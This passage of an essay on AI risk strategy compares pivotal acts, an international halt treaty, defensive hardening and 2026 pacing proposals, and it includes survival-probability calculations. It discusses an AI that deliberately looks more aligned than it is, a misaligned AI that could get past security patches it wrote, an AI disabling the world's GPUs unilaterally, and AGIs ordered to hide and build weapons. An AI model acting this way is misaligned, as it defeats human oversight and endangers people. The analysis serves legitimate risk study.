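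Countries that refuse to join are the hardest part of the problem. Others can decline to sell them chips or connect to their networks, but a country that already has enough chips can ignore this. The coalition then has to accept a gap in enforcement or use force. MIRI's draft authorizes force, so Yudkowsky's own institute has now answered his question about violence. The answer is frightening, as he said an honest one would be. But it specifies who may attack, on what evidence and when they have to stop, so people can argue about those rules and change them.

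The draft also partly addresses another objection to Critch. In 2022, a commenter complained that everyone could picture the world after a pivotal act, in which nobody else has the hardware to build AGI, but that no pivotal process was as concrete. The halt is as concrete, although governments may never agree to it.

### One AI that disables every GPU

In the last case, a single developer's AI destroys or disables the world's GPUs without their owners' consent, and nobody can correct it in time.

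People could eventually build new chips. The MIRI drafters guess that if existing chips and the chip industry were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI. Rebuilding would be quicker if the factories survived, unless the machines stayed active and destroyed the new chips too.

Giving the developer's staff the final decision may be less of a safeguard than it seems. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that a company with an AI it trusts will ask the AI whether to act alone. A well-aligned AI would talk the company out of a bad plan or into a good one, so the company's earlier opinion of pivotal acts would hardly matter. If that is right, the decision depends on the AI's judgement even when a person formally makes it. A badly aligned AI could give the same advice for its own reasons, and the staff would have little way of telling the difference.

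| | Stops projects? | Who agreed? | Who can trigger it? | Can people undo it? | Does an AI decide? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary register | No | Every owner who joins | Nobody | Yes | No | Owners who join |
| Agreed halt | Yes | Member governments | Any member, for force | Mostly, but not a strike | No | Whole world |
| Threat of sabotage | Yes | Not the target | Any state with the means | Sometimes | No | Projects that rivals notice |
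| Pulse emitters | Yes | Those who build the network | Whoever operates each part | No | It raises the alarm | Whole world, if complete |
| One AI disabling all GPUs | Yes | Nobody outside the developer | One developer | Only with new chips | Largely | Whole world |

The halt reaches further than sabotage, but it is easier to reverse and more people have agreed to it. So a worldwide measure is not always the one most like a pivotal act.

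### From pivotal acts to a treaty

Several people who once favored a pivotal act now want governments to agree to halt AI development. Yudkowsky argued for a halt in *Time* magazine in 2023, and said the governments involved should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Another long-standing defender of pivotal acts no longer considers the AI-enabled kind the best way forward. This writer thinks that alignment is too hard for people to rely on an aligned AI to save them, and that they should stop AI development and try to enhance human intelligence so that a later generation is better able to solve the problem.

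The change follows naturally from pessimism about alignment. To carry out a pivotal act, a developer has to build a very powerful AI that does what it should. Inspectors and soldiers can enforce a halt without one, so someone who gives up on aligning AI in time can still hope for a treaty. But the political problem of a treaty is also unsolved.

Some people want to keep AI-enabled pivotal acts as a last resort in case diplomacy fails. One writer asks how anyone would know in time that diplomacy had failed. Preparing the last resort could also help cause that failure, because a government is unlikely to give up its own AI projects while it suspects a foreign company of planning to disable them.

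Others argue that a treaty is not an alternative to a pivotal act, because a halt that lasted long enough to make the world safe would itself be one, even if many actors carried it out together. They expect a halt that relies on today's tools to break down before people have solved alignment, so they would use limited AI systems to improve computer security and chip monitoring. An opponent answers that a government would never agree, even internally, to use enforcement tools of superhuman power, and that whoever used them would surprise most of the world, destroy trust and perhaps start a conflict.

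### Proposals to pace development in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

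Embedded evaluators resemble a voluntary chip register, because a company that invites them in can presumably ask them to leave. But they would see much more than a list of chips, and could tell outsiders when a company was approaching a dangerous level of ability. Coordinating the pace of AI development would go further, since companies would agree to hold back their own projects, but it would not stop a company that refused to take part.

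The US government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement quoted by The Express Tribune.

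Neither the channel nor the talks limit what anyone may train, but a government that suspects a dangerous project abroad could use the channel to ask about it before deciding to attack. The other side could use it to warn of an accident before anybody mistakes it for an attack. MIRI's drafters list hotlines between the two governments among the steps that countries could take immediately, long before a halt.

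The tighter US controls on chips for China are not a step towards a joint halt, because China has not agreed to them and they do not restrict American projects. They could even make a halt harder to negotiate if Chinese leaders conclude that a halt is really meant to preserve an American lead.

In mid-2025, MIRI's drafters judged that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt. By late 2026 the two governments had at least agreed to discuss the subject, but the measures that companies and governments had adopted were still much closer to the register than to the halt.

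### A boundary of kind or of degree

Hardening and enforcement differ mostly in kind rather than scale. Even if every hospital in the world repaired its software, everyone else would still be free to build what they like, whereas an inspector who orders a laboratory to switch off its chips takes away some of that freedom, even if she acts lawfully.

Some cases near the line are hard to classify. A cloud company that turns away a customer with a dangerous project is controlling the use of its own machines, much as a bank controls its own building when it throws out an intruder. If the customer can rent chips elsewhere, the refusal does little more than protect the company. But the project stops if every cloud company refuses at once, even though none of them has touched anyone else's property.

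Beyond that line, enforcement comes closer to a pivotal act as fewer people have to agree to it and fewer can stop or undo it. It becomes the kind of pivotal act Critch fears when a single actor can impose it on the whole world and nobody else can refuse.

A coalition could reach that point gradually, with everyone's consent at each step. MIRI's draft mentions, but does not adopt, switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. Suppose the two countries installed such switches, extended them to every country, and later let one AI system operate them because people reacted too slowly. That AI would then be able to carry out a pivotal act, although no one would have done so yet.

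## Whether hardening can end the period of acute risk

Repairing hospitals' software or halting AI training worldwide could make the next few years safer. That alone would not end the period of acute risk, because even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over enough years.

### Adding up the risk

Call the chance of an irreversible catastrophe r₁ in the first year, r₂ in the second, and so on. If each is small, the chance of getting through all those years is very nearly

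survival = exp(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …))

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a continuous version of this formula to study how technological progress affects the risk of extinction. They point out that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum over all future years is finite. The yearly risk therefore has to fall towards zero, and it has to fall fast enough.

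Three cases with invented numbers show how much this matters:

- The risk stays at 5% a year. After 50 years the sum is 2.5, and exp(−2.5) is about 8%.
- The risk starts at 5% and falls smoothly, halving every two years. The sum over all time is 0.05 × 2 / ln 2, or about 0.144, so humanity has an 87% chance of surviving for good.
- The risk starts at 5% but falls only to a floor of 0.5%. Over 50 years the floor adds 0.25 to the sum, and the other 4.5%, which halves every two years, adds 0.13. That leaves about a 68% chance of survival.

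| Yearly risk | Survival after 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 61% | 8% | Under 0.01% | 0% |
| Halves every two years | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Falls to a floor of 0.5% | 84% | 68% | 32% | 0% |

We can reasonably say the period has ended once the total future risk is below 1%. In the halving case, that takes about eight years. With the floor, it never happens, because the floor alone adds 1% every two years.

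After ten years, the halving case and the floor case look almost the same. Survivors in either case would have seen no catastrophe, so they could not use that record to work out which case they were in. They would need other evidence, such as how many routes to catastrophe remained open.

Some risk could plausibly remain however much the world is hardened. RAND warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the world as companies and governments build AI agents into complicated systems. Most incidents would be far from irreversible, but any of them could get out of hand. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* doubts that the risk would stay constant forever, since it should be harder to kill 10^20 people than 10^10. But having a larger and more scattered population would protect less against a superintelligence than against a virus, because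 a superintelligence could follow people wherever they went.

### Herd's argument that someone will attack

Seth Herd, who works on alignment, thinks the risk could rise even if developers learn to align their systems. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* sets out his reasons:

1. Developers will probably build the first AGIs to follow orders. That looks easier than giving them good values, and the people in charge like having power.
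2. Those people may not dare to carry out a pivotal act. More and more owners then get an AGI that can improve itself.
3. Sooner or later an owner tells an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, make itself more intelligent, and develop weapons until it has one that works. The factories could be underground or, if necessary, far from Earth.
4. Whoever attacks first probably wins, because it is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to stop one.

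Decent owners will hesitate to give such an order, so Herd expects the first attacker to be one of the worst owners. The risk also rises with the number of owners. If each has an independent 0.5% chance a year of giving the order, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 2.5% with five owners and 39% with a hundred.

Much of the hardening in earlier sections would not stop this plan. An AI that builds its own factories doesn't need to break into a hospital. Using up free energy doesn't help much either, because the AI can use minerals and power that nobody else wants.

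One commenter saw a contradiction in the argument. In the commenter's view, if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act should be easy, since it is also a first attack, but if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker can't stop others from building new AIs and taking its place. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so good people may put it off until someone worse acts.

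The weaker point is whether weapons development could be hidden. Herd cites Eli Tyre's analysis that the need for a pre-emptive act depends partly on whether someone can develop decisive weapons cheaply or quietly. Secrecy seems doubtful early on, for the same reasons that a chip-melting project would be hard to hide. Defenders could find a secret factory by watching for unusual purchases and heat. Advanced robots would replace the workers and perhaps make most of the purchases unnecessary, so this monitoring would gradually become less effective.

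Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, much as it has survived nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely. He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits of their AI.

### Yudkowsky's deadline and Bostrom's urn

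Yudkowsky claims that restraint by the leading developers only delays the deadline. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list, he says the deadline would lift only if progress in both hardware and software halted completely across the whole Earth, and hardening halts neither.

Supporters of hardening can answer that a careless developer who builds a dangerous system in 2035 would release it into a world with stronger defensive systems and repaired software. This answer works only if the developer's AI is weaker than the defenders' or has few ways to do serious harm.

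Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more general reason for doubt. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody knew that before the research was done.

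The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No mechanism reliably solves global problems when countries' vital security interests conflict.
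- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers much more than extinction, since he counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The AI equivalent of the easily made nuclear bomb he imagines would be a published method for training a dangerous system on an office computer. Training a system of a given capability takes fewer chips over time, which brings that closer.

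On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes it affordable to keep the damage within acceptable limits. Hardening aims to do this. If no such technology is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Like Buterin, Bostrom wants people to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but he says this alone can't solve a problem in which destruction remains much easier than protection.

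Reducing the number of people who want destruction would not help much either. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%, because in many cases very few people would be enough to cause the destruction.

His argument shows that supporters of hardening have to establish that good enough protection exists for every catastrophic use of AI and that people can afford it. It doesn't show that AI is a black ball, and there are three ways they might still succeed.

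### Defence that stays cheaper than attack

Hardening would end the period directly if blocking every kind of catastrophic attack took fewer resources than carrying one out, and this stayed true however capable AI became. Encryption shows what this could look like. Each bit added to a secret key takes almost no extra computation to use but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so twenty more bits cancel out a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power. A correct proof that a program is secure has a similar advantage, because it stays true however clever the attacker is.

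Even encryption can fail, since an attacker may find a better method than trying every key. This is why institutions now have to prepare for quantum computers. Physical defences lack encryption's advantage that one extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Doubling the protection of a building or a city usually takes much more work than adding a bit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for hope. As societies get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In their model the yearly risk is proportional to

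A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of its potential consumption that society allows itself. The rest goes on safety. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and nobody spends more on safety, the risk doubles. If society instead puts the whole gain into safety, x halves, consumption stays the same, and the risk falls by half (2 × ¼).

For risk to halve every two years, technology would have to double every two years, with all the gains going into safety. At ordinary growth of 2% a year, doubling takes about 35 years. If the risk started at 5% and halved every 35 years, humanity would have about an 8% chance of lasting survival. Growth alone is much too slow at that level of risk, although AI might speed it up.

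The model also has one planner who weighs the benefits of technology against the risks for everyone. Real AI developers keep most of the profit from taking a risk and bear little of the harm. Liability rules like those Buterin proposes would bring their incentives closer to the planner's, but no one could collect damages after human extinction.

The best objection to permanent defence is that an attacker may use a method nobody has imagined. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a misaligned superintelligence kills most or all of humanity. Vitalik Buterin accepted the rest of the scenario for the sake of argument, but after considering the AI's possible weapons, including biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, he concluded that its victory was far from certain, mostly because people would have defensive technology by then. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post about Buterin's reply, argues that a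 superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of.

Some defences work against threats nobody has foreseen. An air filter removes new viruses, and a spare food supply is useful in many disasters. But defenders can test themselves only against attacks they know about or can invent, so they might never be sure they had won. They would also have to trust whatever designed the defences, because a misaligned AI that had written the world's security patches could get past them.

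### Stronger defenders in each generation

Hardening might only have to hold until people and modestly aligned AI have built better-aligned systems, which would then defend the world against the next generation and help to align their own successors. Carlsmith hopes that AI that is safe to use will keep ahead of dangerous AI in this way.

For hardening to end the period of acute risk, each handover from one generation of AI systems to the next has to be safer than the last. Suppose a new generation arrives every year, and each has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw that the previous one misses. After 50 generations, the chance that none has had such a flaw is about 60%, and it keeps falling. If better methods instead halve the chance of a fatal flaw with each generation, the total chance over all generations is only about 2%.

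*AGI Ruin* contains the strongest argument against this. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in more capable systems, or to return after developers have apparently fixed them. One such problem is that a system may deliberately look more aligned than it is. Without other information, he would guess that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear naturally after this one. By then, developers could no longer treat good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment.

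Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky says this works only if they foresee all the problems, create them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still hold when the real problems arrive. These conditions are demanding, and nobody can tell in advance whether developers have met them.

Hardening can give developers a little more room for error. An AI that would take over a badly defended world might do serious damage to a well-defended one without taking it over, and developers could learn from that failure. Better defences therefore raise the level of ability at which developers can't recover from a first mistake. They don't remove that level, so developers still have to align the systems that eventually cross it.

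The AI systems doing the hardening also add to the danger as they become more capable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) expects its proposed measures to limit the risk now and in the near future, but warns that more capable AI will undermine society's resilience. People will also have more to gain from giving AI broad permissions in important systems, and once they do, a small event may be enough to cause a disaster.

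Good alignment wouldn't solve Herd's problem either, because an AI that faithfully obeys a malicious owner is aligned with that owner. Stronger defenders end the period of acute risk only if they stay well ahead of every attacker, or if governments use the time to reach an agreement that keeps dangerous systems away from malicious owners.

### An enforceable agreement

Hardening could give governments time to negotiate an agreement, and it could make the agreement easier to keep. Inspectors can trust their records more when nobody can hack the registry. A government may also accept a small risk of cheating if a single hidden project could do only limited damage.

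The two kinds of protection multiply. Suppose that without either, careless developers would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If an agreement prevented 90% of those catastrophes, and hardening contained 90% of the rest, the yearly risk would fall to 0.05%. Humanity would then have a 98% chance of surviving 50 years, but only about a 61% chance of surviving 1,000. Enforcement therefore has to keep improving, or the agreement has to be a temporary measure until someone finds a better solution.

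The nuclear weapons agreements that serve as precedents took a long time to reach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists them. States established the IAEA's founding statute in 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their arsenals, in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation. At a constant risk of 5% a year, the chance of catastrophe during nine years of talks would be 36%.

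GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) says that the major powers are starting to agree on AI's most catastrophic dangers, although it calls the evidence scattered. Letting a rival inspect their data centres would be much harder for these powers than agreeing on the dangers.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Its six authors think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but not prevent it. If the risk halved every two years, a 14-year delay would be plenty. If it stayed at 5% a year, humanity would have only an even chance of reaching 2040.

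The most serious objection to an agreement is that enforcing it might eventually require surveillance of everyone. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require highly effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officials. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

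He leaves aside most of the arguments against such a system. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes one of them, that worldwide surveillance would make totalitarian rule more likely, including rule that nobody could ever end. The post's author currently rejects such surveillance, though without much confidence in the details. Permanent totalitarian rule could be an irreversible catastrophe, so its yearly probability should be added to the yearly risk from AI.

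Inspecting large data centres is much less intrusive than putting a camera on everyone, but inspections will have to spread as AI projects need fewer chips. Hardening can limit how far they spread, because a government has less reason to search people's homes for small hidden projects when those projects can do less damage.

Hardening might also weaken support for an agreement. If defences stop most attacks, voters will see fewer disasters and legislators may conclude that the danger has passed. Defenders could reduce this problem by publishing reports of attacks that nearly succeeded.

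### Would a pivotal act end it?

The same calculation applies to a pivotal act. Suppose one removes all the risk for ten years, after which people rebuild the chip factories and the risk returns to 5% a year. The chance of surviving 50 years rises from 8% to 14%, or to 12% if the act itself has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. Over a long enough future, the chance still approaches zero. If people find a lasting solution during the ten years, their chance of surviving is 90%, given the same 10% risk from the act.

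Yudkowsky doesn't consider destroying every chip factory once to be pivotal, because a generation later there would be new factories, or better algorithms would make the surviving chips dangerous. Microscopic machines that stayed active and prevented anyone from building new clusters would meet his standard. But chip designers would study what the machines attacked and try to make AI chips that passed for ordinary processors, so someone would have to keep updating the machines after the initial act.

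Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* that an act might gain little time even if it permanently removed outside rivals. He imagines a group of people who keep improving a method of raising human intelligence and try each new version on only a quarter of the group in case of side effects. They build a limited AI that copies them into computers, protects them from every rival and gives them unlimited time to think. By majority vote, they can take away a member's vote or launch a sovereign AI, which would act on its own judgement.

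Then the members who received the latest treatment realise that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they may bar the changed members from voting. The changed members can protect what they care about only by getting a sovereign launched soon, and a popular design already exists, though nobody has examined it thoroughly. They are also the cleverest people in the group, so they may be able to convince everyone else that waiting is dangerous.

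The design could have a disastrous flaw. Cederborg says that one well-known proposal for an AI that combines everybody's wishes gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and that this went unnoticed for many years. Designers who can build an AI that does what they intend may still be wrong about what it should do.

Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. Suppose a limited AI will launch a sovereign only if two-thirds of voters agree. A movement with 70% support that loses half a percentage point a year would fall below two-thirds in less than seven years, so its members may decide to risk a launch while they still have the votes.

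These stories show that a group without rivals could still rush, though they don't show how likely that is. The founders could forbid any launch for a century, but the ban would hold only if the limited AI enforced it against later majorities, and the founders would then in effect be governing their successors.

### Does a lasting act need a lasting ruler?

Some acts could have lasting effects without anyone staying in charge. If people became much more intelligent, the change could last after the AI that made it possible was gone. An AI that gave every country excellent defences could then let those countries run them. But if an act only stops other people from building AI, its effect wears off unless somebody keeps stopping them.

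*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief that the first developer of advanced AI could turn a temporary lead into an advantage that lasts indefinitely. That developer could ban every new AI project, and would also decide what counted as one, who could own powerful computers and when the ban should end. Anyone who made those decisions for the whole world would be ruling it in that respect, even if elections and courts continued as before.

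A pivotal act that relied on permanent rule would not necessarily bring the risk close to zero, because it would replace one yearly risk with another. If there were a 1% chance each year that the ruler lost control or used its power disastrously, the chance of avoiding both for a century would be about 37%.

Alternatively, the actor could stop dangerous projects for a few years and then hand over its power, either by passing enforcement to a coalition of governments or by helping everyone build defences. This would gain some time, but success would still depend on the same agreement or hardening that the act was meant to make unnecessary. The act's backers would also have to give up power voluntarily to governments they had just overruled.

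### The speed of progress and the leader's margin

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. If everything in the halving case happened twice as fast, the chance of lasting survival would rise from 87% to 93%. They also warn that stopping progress altogether would leave the yearly risk above zero for ever, so on their argument a permanent halt would end no better than a permanent race.

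They make an important exception for cases in which dangerous technology speeds up and safety measures don't. In one of their examples, dangerous technology multiplies the yearly risk by (1 + t)^k after t years, while safety measures divide it by (1 + t)². Suppose the risk starts at 5% a year. If k is 0.5, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting survival. If k is 1.5, the yearly risk still falls, to 0.7% after 50 years, but so slowly that the chance of survival goes to zero in the long run. The chance of surviving the first 50 years is about 54%.

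AI looks more like the exception, because research can speed up much faster than factories can make air filters or hospitals can install patches. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, a key question is whether people can deploy its defensive uses before harmful ones spread. Slower AI development therefore favours hardening, as long as the defensive work continues at full speed. However, the paper adds that rapid progress could also frighten governments into acting.

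If most of the danger comes from each new generation of AI rather than from time spent with existing ones, going through the same generations more slowly would not by itself make them safer. The extra time helps only if developers use it to test each generation better or decide not to build some of them.

The leader's margin over its rivals affects both plans. If careful developers are two years ahead, their AI can find weaknesses and help repair them before an equally capable attacker appears, but if the lead is only four months, many hospitals will still be waiting for patches when the attacker arrives. A longer lead also makes a pivotal act easier and gives the leader more opportunity to take power for itself.

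Rivals can shrink the margin by stealing a model or sabotaging its developer. *Against racing to AGI* points out that attacks, or even the threat of them, can keep a leading developer from getting far ahead, depending on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders more. Successful hardening would therefore widen the leader's margin, because its computers would be safer too. The wider margin is useful if the leader spends the time on defence and shares its tools, but if it keeps them to itself, better security could help create the single dominant power that hardening was supposed to avoid.
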